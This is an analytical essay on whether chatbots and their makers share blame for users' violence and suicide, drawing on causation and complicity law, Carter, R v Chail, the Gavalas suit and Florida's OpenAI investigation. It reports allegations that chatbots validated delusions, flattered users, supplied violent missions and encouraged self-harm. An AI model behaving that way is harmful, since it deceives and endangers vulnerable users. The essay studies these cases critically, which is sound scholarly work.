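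The rule explains why we stop tracing the cause of a fire when we reach the arsonist, but it explains less clearly why finding him should clear whoever talked him into it. "Causation in the Law", an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with Hart and Honoré's book, raises the problem of why a later contribution should remove an earlier one. It also suggests that the law holds us responsible more readily for acts we give others a reason to commit than for acts we merely give them an opportunity to commit. If so, the rule gives much more protection to a chatbot that told a stranger when a building was busy than to one that told him he was right to hate the people in it.

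### Causing a free act

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that an act can belong to more than one person. In "Causing Voluntary Actions", which *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes at length, he pointed out that people often trigger one another's actions. If a trivial remark sets someone off, most of the explanation lies in his own character, and we treat the act as his alone. If it took a very strong stimulus to move someone who would otherwise have resisted, the act also belongs to whoever supplied the stimulus, even though the person still decided to do it. Feinberg also thought that the more predictable a reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal link, whether or not it is voluntary. This fits how we treat good deeds, since we can thank an essayist for persuading someone to donate a kidney without giving the donor any less credit.

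*Novus Actus and Beyond* tests Feinberg's account on two English murder cases. In *Wallace*, a woman's attack left her former lover in constant pain. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. Doctors there found him of sound mind and his request well considered. His decision looks free, deliberate and informed, yet the Court of Appeal let a jury decide whether she had murdered him. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm. The article argues that on Feinberg's account she plainly caused his death, because only the ruin of his life could have led such a resilient man to choose to die.

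In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind. One evening he encouraged the victim to drink heavily, and the victim died. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that the victim's choice to drink was uninformed because he didn't know that his companion wanted him dead. The article argues that this reasoning is strained, because the victim knew exactly what he was drinking, and that the months of manipulation and the intention behind them are a better basis for the conviction.

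In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that someone can be fully blameworthy for another person's free act without deceiving or pressuring that person. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, and that Omar, who believes the death was an accident, would very probably kill Mouzone if he learned the truth. Stringer tells Omar the truth, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does.

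Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, and assumes that both plans have an 80 percent chance of success. Either way, Stringer directly controls only a small movement of his tongue or finger. He makes it to bring about Mouzone's death, and it does so in the way he expected. If that makes him fully to blame when he uses a gun, Blomberg sees no reason why he should be less to blame when he uses Omar, who is also fully to blame. Michael Zimmerman had earlier defended a similar view in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985). Many philosophers disagree. Some hold that only Omar can be responsible for the killing. Others hold that Stringer is responsible for the death but not for the act of killing, a distinction that Blomberg thinks is morally irrelevant.

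The example is convincing largely because Stringer intends the killing. A detective who tells Omar the same truth, knowing that he might take revenge, is at worst reckless. Blomberg thinks it plausible that reckless or negligent speakers can also share the blame, though not fully. His argument therefore gives good reason to think a user's free choice doesn't automatically clear whoever persuaded them. It is harder to say how much blame is left when nobody meant any harm, as is usually the case with chatbots.

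### What weakens a choice

Even on Williams's strict view, a later actor takes over responsibility from an earlier one only if he is old enough, of sound mind, fully informed and not under intimidation or other pressure that the earlier actor created. Many of the users in the chatbot lawsuits fail at least one of these conditions.

Adam Raine was sixteen, an age at which someone can understand that death is permanent and still be a poor judge of whether his despair will last. Delusion and deception by others both leave a person able to reason but give him false premises. In *Field*, the court compared the victim to a weak swimmer whose false friend promises to rescue him if he gets into trouble. The swimmer chooses to swim out, but because he expects to be rescued, he doesn't knowingly accept the real danger.

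Dependence makes it harder to refuse. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people who depend emotionally on someone are easier to exploit, and that chatbots with human names and manners encourage such dependence even in users who know they are talking to a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot Eliza in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, even though it did little more than turn their statements into questions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* makes a related criticism of *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which the Lords treated an addict craving his next dose as a free and informed agent.

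A crisis takes away the time people usually have to change their minds. It also affects some choices more than others. A desperate man may be capable of choosing a phone contract but unable to resist the one companion who tells him that his family has given up on him.

Any of these weaknesses can reduce the user's responsibility, whatever the persuader knew. A weakness increases the persuader's responsibility only if the persuader created it, exploited it or had reason to notice it. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, a persuader who consciously exploits someone's fragility is no less responsible because little persuasion was needed, though Feinberg's account might seem to suggest otherwise.

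### Reasons, tricks and agreement

Someone who persuades rationally offers reasons that the listener can check and reject, while a manipulator bypasses the listener's judgment or exploits its weak points. Krook compares definitions of manipulation from medicine, politics and law and finds deception or trickery in all of them. Those definitions seem too narrow, because a person can manipulate with the truth, such as by reminding a grieving man every night of each thing he did wrong. Rational persuasion can also be wicked, since Stringer gives Omar only a true and relevant fact.

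In experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, Murray and Lombrozo confirmed earlier findings that people assign less responsibility to someone who acts because another person has manipulated them.

Validation doesn't look like manipulation, because the chatbot merely agrees. But another person's agreement is normally evidence, and it is evidence only if that person might have disagreed. Imagine a man who suspects that his mother is poisoning him and asks his brother. If the suspicion were true, the brother would agree 80 percent of the time, and if it were false, 5 percent of the time. The brother's yes should therefore multiply the odds that the suspicion is true by

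P(yes if true) / P(yes if false) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

A chatbot that says yes 95 percent of the time, whether or not the man's worry is true, multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so its agreement is not evidence. But if he gives its yes the same weight as his brother's, he multiplies the odds by 16. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, one yes takes him to 16 to 100, or about 14 percent. If he treats a second yes as independent, he reaches 256 to 100, or about 72 percent, and his passing worry has become a strong belief even though he has learned nothing.

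Validation affects the user much as manipulation does, because he reasons sensibly from a meaningless signal. Some philosophers would not call it manipulation unless someone intended the effect. Intent makes little difference to how far we should excuse the user, but it matters more to how harshly we should judge whoever supplied the agreement, because misleading a frightened man deliberately is worse than doing so carelessly.

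### When the user is an innocent agent

The law calls a person an innocent agent if someone else uses him to do harm and he isn't responsible for his actions. It treats whoever used him as having done the harm directly. The encyclopedia entry's examples are people who were hypnotized or drugged, and people who were deceived into thinking that the property they were wrecking was supposed to be wrecked.

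Soelberg fits this description only in part. The English judges who wrote the M'Naghten rules on insanity in 1843 proposed judging a man with a partial delusion as if what he imagined were true. They would excuse him for killing someone he believed was in the act of trying to kill him, but not for killing in revenge for an imagined injury. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that, according to Soelberg's estate, ChatGPT convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. If so, he may have thought he was defending himself, though a man who fears slow poisoning can usually leave the house rather than kill. No court examined his state of mind. The delusion may also explain why he killed his mother better than it explains why he killed himself.

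The allegations in *Gavalas v. Google* come closer. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as writing. His father sued in March 2026. According to the suit, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Gemini's tone changed after Gavalas began using its voice version. It allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for, called him its husband and talked as if it were influencing real-world events. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that, according to the complaint, Gemini convinced him that it was a conscious superintelligence, that he was to lead a war to free it, that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

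The suit alleges that on 29 September Gavalas followed Gemini's instructions and went armed to a storage area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and leave no witnesses. No truck came. Over the next few days, Gemini allegedly gave him more missions and then presented death as a way of joining it. He repeatedly expressed doubts about dying and worried about his family, and the suit says that Gemini told him to leave goodbye letters and videos. He died by suicide on 2 October. Google says that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

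If these allegations are true, the chatbot supplied both the story and the orders, so very little of the airport plan came from Gavalas. He still wasn't quite an innocent agent. Under the M'Naghten rules, a court would judge him as if the war were real, and even in a real war a soldier may not kill a passing driver for being a witness. Gavalas's doubts about dying suggest that some of his judgment survived. They make him more responsible than a man under hypnosis, but they also make the chatbot's alleged replies worse, because someone who voices doubts can still be dissuaded.

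Google's statement that Gemini identified itself as AI doesn't fully answer the charge of deception. According to the complaint, Gavalas already believed that Gemini was a conscious AI in love with him. A reminder that Gemini was AI would not have contradicted that belief. The hotline referrals are a better defense, depending on when they came and what Gemini said next.

Innocent agency also requires someone who uses another person to commit the act. If nobody at Google meant Gavalas to hurt anyone, the doctrine applies only if the model can count as using him.

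### Commonwealth v. Carter

The best-known American ruling that words alone can cause a suicide is the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019). Carter was seventeen and Conrad Roy was eighteen when Roy killed himself in July 2014. They had met in 2012 and rarely saw each other, but they texted and phoned constantly, often about his depression. Roy had attempted suicide several times before, but each time he had stopped or sought rescue.

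At first Carter urged him to get help, and in early June 2014 she asked him to join her at a psychiatric hospital where she was going for an eating disorder. After he refused, she began helping him plan his death. She told him that his family would accept it, scolded him for putting it off and made him promise to do it. Two days before he died, she told friends that he was missing, although she was in contact with him. Prosecutors called this a dry run and argued that she wanted her friends' attention and feared looking like a liar if he lived.

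On 12 July, Roy and Carter had two phone calls of more than forty minutes each while Roy was attempting suicide in his truck. No record exists of what they said. Two months later, Carter texted a friend that he had become scared and got out, and that she had told him to get back in. Carter never called for help. More than two hours after the second call, she texted Roy's sister to ask where he was, without explaining what she knew.

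Carter waived her right to a jury, and in 2017 a judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced her to two and a half years, with fifteen months to serve. The judge found that her messages before that evening were reckless but had not caused the death, because Roy had researched, prepared and begun the attempt himself. When Roy got out of the truck, he broke this "chain of self-causation", much as he had saved himself before. Carter then sent a frightened and mentally ill young man back into the truck, knowing the danger, and did nothing while he died.

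The Supreme Judicial Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that words can cause a suicide if they overpower a vulnerable person's will to live. The trial judge never expressly said that Carter coerced Roy, but the court held that his finding of causation implied that her words had overpowered Roy's will. It also cited an 1816 case in which a prisoner had urged the man in the next cell to kill himself. The judge there told the jury that advice alone could amount to homicide, though the jury acquitted. The court said its ruling did not cover general discussion of suicide, or conversations with terminally ill adults about ending their lives.

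The conviction depends on one instruction, and the only evidence of it is a text that Carter wrote while blaming herself for Roy's death. The court held that his death and her earlier messages corroborated the text. The messages show that she had been pressing him, but neither they nor his death shows what she said on the phone.

The court's reasoning about causation is also awkward. If weeks of pressure gave Carter such a hold over Roy that one order could overcome him, it is odd to say that those weeks caused nothing. Roy could have hung up, so the court had to describe his decision almost as if she had shoved him, and it did not say how much pressure turns encouragement into coercion. Carter argued that she had only encouraged him, that the law had not given her fair notice, and that the conviction violated her right to free speech.

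The court seems to have assumed that either Roy acted freely or Carter caused his death. On Feinberg's account, it could have said that Roy chose to go back and that Carter was also to blame, because she pushed him when he was trying to save himself. That would be more plausible than saying he had no will left. The same reasoning would apply to Raine, if he wanted to leave a sign for his parents and ChatGPT talked him out of it.

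### R v Chail

In *R v Chail*, an English court had extracts from the chatbot conversations, a living defendant and six days of psychiatric evidence. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer approached Jaswant Singh Chail, aged nineteen, who was holding a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the crossbow when the officer told him to. He later pleaded guilty to three offenses, including one under the Treason Act 1842.

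*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes how Chail joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. Within days he told it he was an assassin. On 11 December, when he said his purpose would probably end in his death, the chatbot replied that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. When he asked on 22 December about going after his target sooner, it reassured him. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. The chatbot told him it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

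The chatbot that Krook describes as encouraging Chail to kill the Queen may have strengthened his resolve and then helped to stop him. Chail had conceived the plan in early 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika. He told police that he gave himself up because he remembered hearing that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

The conversations also show that it can make little difference when a chatbot admits it is a machine. On 18 December, Chail suggested that Sarai loved him only because it was programmed to, and Sarai replied that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real.

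Three psychiatrists disagreed about how ill he had been. Dr Brown, who was treating him, diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Dr Hafferty, who had treated him earlier, thought that psychosis and depression had critically impaired his judgment. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, found no psychosis and nothing that reduced his responsibility. But Blackwood, too, thought that the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. On Blackwood's view, then, the chatbot may have influenced a man who was fully responsible for what he did, which Feinberg and Blomberg say is possible.

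Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, possibly as early as September, and had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But he judged Chail's responsibility "still significant". Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to her, and had hidden his preparations. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital and continuing in prison once he was well enough. He reduced the sentence for each offense by about a sixth for mental disorder and made no separate reduction for anything the chatbot had said.

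The order of events counted heavily against Chail. If the idea of killing the Queen had first come up in his conversations with Sarai, when he was already psychotic, Hilliard would have lost his main reason for calling Chail's responsibility significant. The Gavalas suit alleges something close to this alternative, with the chatbot supplying the mission. Hilliard had to decide only how much blame Chail deserved, so his answer doesn't settle whether the company behind Replika deserved any.

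### How much blame the choice removes

A persuader bears little or no blame for harm a user chooses to do if the user is a competent adult with time to think, the persuader gave him honest reasons or ordinary information, and nothing the user said suggested he was about to do harm. For example, someone who tells a stranger when a student union is busy, and has heard nothing else from him, bears little or no blame if the stranger uses that information to hurt people there.

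A persuader is still partly to blame for a decision that was largely the user's own if the persuader argued for the harm, praised it or confirmed the belief behind it, and had reason to notice where the conversation was heading. A human friend who had answered Chail as Sarai did would be partly to blame in this way. The plan was Chail's, and the encouragement came late and was mixed with attempts to restrain him, but the friend would have known exactly what he meant to do. Judging by Soelberg's public chats, a human adviser who had said the same things to him would be at least this much to blame, and more so if the adviser had created his fear of his mother rather than agreed with it.

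Most of the blame falls on the persuader when the user's judgment is failing and the persuader caused that failure, exploited it or kept pressing after the user began to pull back. *Field* is such a case, and so is *Carter* if Carter gave the order she described. A human who did what the Gavalas suit alleges Gemini did would also bear most of the blame. In the extreme case, the user is an innocent agent and bears no blame.

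But a user's innocence doesn't always mean that someone else is guilty. A user who hides a delusion behind sensible questions may be barely responsible for what he does next, and someone who answered in good faith may not be responsible either.

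## What makes someone who encourages a wrong an accomplice

If a man freely decides to kill, Hart and Honoré's rule implies that the friend who talked him into it did not cause the death. Few people would excuse the friend for that reason. Criminal courts hold him responsible under a separate doctrine, complicity, which makes an accomplice liable for a crime that someone else committed. Uthmeier had this doctrine in mind when he said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were human. At the press conference covered in Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), he said it would be charged as "a principal in first-degree murder."

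### Guilt that comes from someone else's crime

Suppose Dan is thinking of burning down a rival's shop, and Mia urges him to do it. To convict Mia as an accomplice to arson, a prosecutor must prove that Dan burned the shop or tried to, that Mia helped or encouraged him, and that she had a guilty state of mind, which usually means she intended him to burn it.

However vile her advice was, Mia is guilty of arson only if Dan burns the shop, even though her own conduct is the same either way. If he does burn it, she faces the same maximum sentence as he does. Lawyers call her guilt derivative because it comes from his.

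Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, explained in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985) that we think of a free act as belonging to the person who chose it. If Mia encourages Dan to burn the shop and he does, she hasn't used him to burn it the way she might use a match. She can be responsible for the fire only if she made herself a party to what he did. That is also why nobody can be an accomplice to a lawful act. Someone who hands a stick to a woman fighting off an attacker helps her hit him, but isn't an accomplice, because she has every right to hit him.

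The principal must have committed the crime, but no court needs to have convicted him of it. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for aiding a tax official's offenses, although another jury had acquitted the official of some of them. So Florida could charge an alleged accomplice to the university shooting before Phoenix Ikner's trial, but it would have to prove Ikner's crime to the accomplice's jury. Even a finding that Ikner was insane wouldn't clear an otherwise guilty helper. Courts either treat the helper as having acted through an innocent agent or hold that insanity excuses only the principal.

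### Whether an accomplice has to make a difference

Dan might have burned the shop without Mia's encouragement, but courts have rarely let accomplices off for that reason. In 1894 the Alabama Supreme Court removed a judge, John Tally, from office for his part in a murder. Tally's brothers-in-law were chasing a man to kill him, and someone sent a telegram to warn him. Tally wired the telegraph operator to hold back the warning, the operator never delivered it, and the brothers killed the man. The court held that Tally was an accomplice if his help made the killing easier, even if the man would in all probability have died anyway.

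Courts have sometimes found encouragement on even thinner evidence. In 1949 the American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins played a concert in London, although he had been allowed into Britain on condition that he not work. Herbert Wilcox, who owned a jazz magazine, bought a ticket, attended the concert and printed an admiring article. In *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951), an English court upheld Wilcox's conviction for aiding the illegal performance, even though Hawkins would surely have played without him.

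In *R v Calhaem* (1985), a woman hired a man to kill her rival. He testified that he had decided not to do it, but went berserk and killed the rival when she screamed. The Court of Appeal upheld the woman's murder conviction, holding that "counseling" a crime requires no causal link between the advice and the act. Florida's statute also uses the verb "counsel", though Florida's judges don't have to read it the same way.

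Kadish's theory can accommodate most of these results. He thinks nobody can prove that a person who acts freely would not have committed the crime without the encouragement, so he asks only whether the encouragement could have contributed. A text message that Dan read on his way to the shop could have contributed, even if he now says he ignored it, but a letter lost in the post could not. Kadish also requires that the accomplice intend to influence or help the principal. A chatbot's reply could easily contribute to a crime, since the user reads it, but a system with no purposes can't intend to influence anyone.

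The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in "Complicity and Causality" (2007) that complicity requires an actual causal contribution. In his view, the principal and the accomplice both make a difference to the world, the accomplice by affecting what the principal does. Like Feinberg, he thinks one person's words can cause another's free act. This view fits *Calhaem* badly, but of the theories it makes the strongest case against a chatbot. A reply that settled a wavering user's doubts made a difference through him, whether or not anyone meant it to. That isn't enough for guilt, because a barking dog can also change a burglar's plans. The contributor must also be able to answer for what it does, and whether a model can is a separate question.

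Christopher Kutz argues that someone can be an accomplice without making any difference to the outcome. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally played his part in what they did together. If airmen could be excused because their individual bombs changed nothing, nobody would be accountable for the destruction.

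On this view, a chatbot without intentions is never an accomplice, however many people it persuades. OpenAI's staff are also not complicit in the Florida shooting, assuming they meant to help build and sell a chatbot and not to take part in a murder. Kutz could still hold them jointly accountable for releasing a dangerous product, even if no single engineer's work made it dangerous.

These theories disagree mostly about people like Wilcox, who meant to take part and probably changed nothing. In the chatbot cases, by contrast, the words may have had a large effect, but perhaps nobody meant any harm by them. Most of the legal argument in these cases is about the mental element. A verdict of complicity is also all or nothing, which is one reason the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin prefer to grade contributions by degree.

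### Purpose, knowledge and indifference

The English judge Patrick Devlin wrote in *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959) that someone who sells a gun knowing the buyer will use it for murder can be an accomplice, even if he wants only the money and doesn't care whether the victim lives or dies. American federal courts have mostly followed Learned Hand, who wrote in *United States v. Peoni* (1938) that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about. Peoni had sold counterfeit bills to a man who resold them. Hand's court reversed Peoni's conviction as an accomplice to the last buyer's crime, although Peoni knew that somebody else would probably end up with the bills.

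Devlin and Hand would disagree about fewer cases than this suggests, because knowledge is good evidence of purpose. A jury may well decide that a man who knew exactly what the gun was for, and sold it anyway, had joined in the plan. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime has the required intent if he knew everything it involved early enough to walk away.

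Florida's standard jury instructions follow Hand. The accomplice must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". He must also have done or said something that was intended to encourage, help or advise the principal, and that did so.

Requiring an accomplice to have the purpose of helping a crime protects ordinary business, but it also acquits some very callous people. A man who hears a stranger rage about his coworkers and then cheerfully tells him when the office is full can be acquitted if he didn't mean to help an attack. Legislators could make recklessness enough, so that anyone who helped while ignoring an obvious risk of crime would be an accomplice. But locksmiths, chemistry teachers and hotel clerks all know that a few of the people they serve will do harm. If they could go to prison as accomplices to whatever those few did, they would have to interrogate everyone.

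The US Supreme Court has recently applied this reasoning to large companies. In January 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law under which anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack must pay damages. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting on their platforms, did too little to remove the group and recommended its videos to users.

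In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against an ISIS victim's family that had sued Twitter for aiding and abetting. The court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar's partner kept his books and helped sell what he stole. When he killed a man during a burglary, a court made her pay damages too. She hadn't known about the killing, but she knew she was part of a criminal enterprise and had helped to run it for years. Twitter had done nothing comparable for ISIS. Its algorithms matched ISIS videos with likely viewers, as they did with any other video.

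The justices also wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that "the more attenuated the nexus" between the help and the wrong, the more a plaintiff must show intentional aid. If the help is direct and extraordinary, a court can more readily infer that the helper meant to take part.

The Supreme Court extended the same thinking to products in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal law shields gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had broken the law themselves. It argued that they had aided illegal sales by dealers. It alleged that they kept supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt, failed to control their distributors, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartel members. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this amounted at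 most to indifference, because the makers sold to everyone through the same channels and Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they wanted the illegal sales to happen.

Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the drug wholesaler in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). The wholesaler had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have used lawfully and had pressed him to buy in bulk. A jury could infer from such dealings with one customer that the company had joined in his crime.

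A chatbot's maker resembles each of these companies in some respects. Like Smith & Wesson, OpenAI offers everyone the same product. But a gun maker never hears what a buyer intends, while a chatbot reads each user's words and answers him individually, which is closer to how the wholesaler dealt with the doctor. OpenAI also can't rely on everything that helped Twitter. *Reading Minds* (Mentzer, 2025) points out that *Taamneh* ultimately rested on the principle that people usually aren't liable for failing to act. Twitter had failed to take down other people's posts, whereas OpenAI's own software wrote the replies to Ikner. The obstacle for a plaintiff or prosecutor is that the individual attention came from a program, and the employees who might have shared the user's purpose never saw his words.

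Both rulings came in civil suits, and the Court did not decide how much the civil and criminal rules differ. A criminal prosecutor would probably have to prove at least as much, and must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Florida's criminal investigation

In Florida's case, Ikner is the principal if he is guilty, and ChatGPT's answers are the contribution. Ryan Hobbs, a lawyer for one victim's family, says in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026) that the chatbot advised the gunman about his weapon moments before he fired. If so, the information may have helped him even if he could have found it elsewhere. Under Tally's case, it would be enough that the answers made the attack easier.

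The mental element for Uthmeier's imaginary human adviser depends on what Ikner's questions revealed. According to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026), in the last hours and minutes before the shooting Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention. A person who read those questions along with his questions about weapons and crowds, and kept answering, would have had strong reason to suspect he was planning a shooting.

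But suspecting that people may die is not the same as consciously intending it. If the adviser answered out of habit, or thought Ikner was a student writing a morbid essay, he was at worst reckless, and Florida's instructions would require a jury to acquit him of murder as an accomplice. Evidence that the adviser urged Ikner on or helped him refine a plan would make the charge much stronger. So Uthmeier may be right that prosecutors would charge such a person, but the questions made public so far don't show that a jury should convict him.

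The actual suspect is a company. Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* argues that a chatbot, like an animal, cannot be an accomplice because it has no guilty mind. American courts can convict a company for crimes its employees commit on its behalf, so prosecutors would normally look for an employee with the necessary intent. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), by two lawyers at Jones Walker, says Florida might try to show that people at OpenAI intended the chatbot to facilitate crime, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored a clear risk. Only the first plainly satisfies the Florida jury instruction.

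Florida's subpoenas are consistent with a search for evidence of knowledge or recklessness. The Florida Attorney General's Office demanded two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for organizational charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. These documents could show that managers heard warnings and did nothing, but they are unlikely to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting.

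Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, compares two American prosecutions to suggest how a court might infer a company's purpose. Managers of Backpage, a site for classified ads, had staff edit prostitution ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. A jury convicted three of the managers, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it carried their parcels like anyone else's. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial without saying why, so it is a weak precedent. The guide highlights how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals and whether the company built its business around them.

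By the families' account, ChatGPT's help was detailed, but on the other two points OpenAI is much more like FedEx. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of daily users and legitimate purposes. She also said that after the shooting OpenAI found an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to the police. Cooperating afterwards doesn't show what the company knew before, but a partner in the crime would be unlikely to do it.

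In Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compares OpenAI to a carmaker, which nobody blames when a driver kills someone. The comparison is right about the company's purpose but less persuasive about the product, because a car doesn't answer questions about where to find a crowd. In the same article, Eugene Volokh, an expert on free speech law, says Uthmeier will have difficulty if he pursues criminal charges.

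Prosecutors who can't prove purpose might charge a crime that doesn't require it, such as manslaughter by what Florida calls culpable negligence. Just Security describes two earlier prosecutions of this kind. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire involving the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto, and a jury acquitted the company. California convicted Marjorie Knoller after one of her dogs killed a neighbor, because she had ignored about thirty incidents and many warnings.

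If prosecutors charged OpenAI with manslaughter, they would not have to show that it wanted the shooting, but they would have to prove that OpenAI itself caused the deaths, which is the problem complicity was meant to solve. Causation would be harder to prove here than in a death caused by a fuel tank or a dog, because Ikner, if he was sane, made a free and deliberate choice to kill.

In April, Florida expanded its investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The accused killer allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. The timing matters because answers given after a killing can't make anyone an accomplice to it, though other offenses cover people who help a killer escape justice.

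Uthmeier's proposed law, announced on 8 September, would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in the state. Lawmakers can't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

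"A chatbot cannot be charged," Uthmeier said, but the corporation behind it can. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that his office didn't say what a company would have to know or intend. If prosecutors had to prove purpose, the law would add little to existing law except new penalties. If they didn't have to prove any state of mind, a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could be convicted because one user fooled its chatbot. Requiring recklessness about a known defect would be easier to defend, and it would punish the company for its own conduct instead of pretending that it had joined in a murder. However it was worded, the new law couldn't apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

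Florida has also sought quicker results in civil court. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Two days later, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

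The Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia may be a better test of the mental element than the Florida one, because people at OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's account and knew far more about her than anyone there seems to have known about Ikner. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the company closed her account months before the attack, and that a human review "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Closing the first account was an attempt to stop helping her, so it is evidence against complicity, even if the company should also have called the police.

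### Why suicide fits badly

An accomplice shares liability for another person's crime. Adam Raine's suicide was not a crime, so even a human adviser who fully intended his death could not have been an accomplice to it.

Two centuries ago, English law treated suicide as a kind of murder, so someone who encouraged a suicide could be guilty of murder too. In *R v Dyson* (1823), a man and a woman had agreed to drown themselves together, and only she died. The judges held that if he had encouraged her, he was guilty of murder as a principal. Parliament stopped treating suicide as a crime in the Suicide Act 1961, mainly out of mercy to people who survived an attempt. It still wanted to punish those who urged others to die, so the same Act made that a separate offense.

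Many American states have done likewise, but their laws differ. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Florida's statute covers only "deliberately assisting", which may leave out someone who merely praised the idea. Massachusetts had no such statute when Conrad Roy died, so prosecutors had to charge Michelle Carter with killing him, and their case depended on the strained claim that her words had overpowered his will. Under a law like California's, they could have charged her with encouraging his suicide without having to make that claim.

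Morally, too, encouraging suicide doesn't fit complicity well. Dan and Mia jointly wrong the shopkeeper, but if Mia urges a desperate friend to die, he is the person she wrongs, not her partner in wronging someone else. Her blame can't come from his, and it would be just as great if he were blameless.

The Greenwich deaths show how awkward it can be to apply accomplice law. If a human friend had knowingly urged Soelberg to kill his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, prosecutors could have charged the friend as an accomplice to her murder but would have needed another offense for Soelberg's own death. Judging by the public chats, even the charge over Adams would probably fail. A friend who merely agreed that she was a poisoner might not have known that her son would kill her, and without that knowledge the friend wouldn't be an accomplice. Accomplice law is therefore poorly suited to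 cases where someone only validates another person's beliefs.

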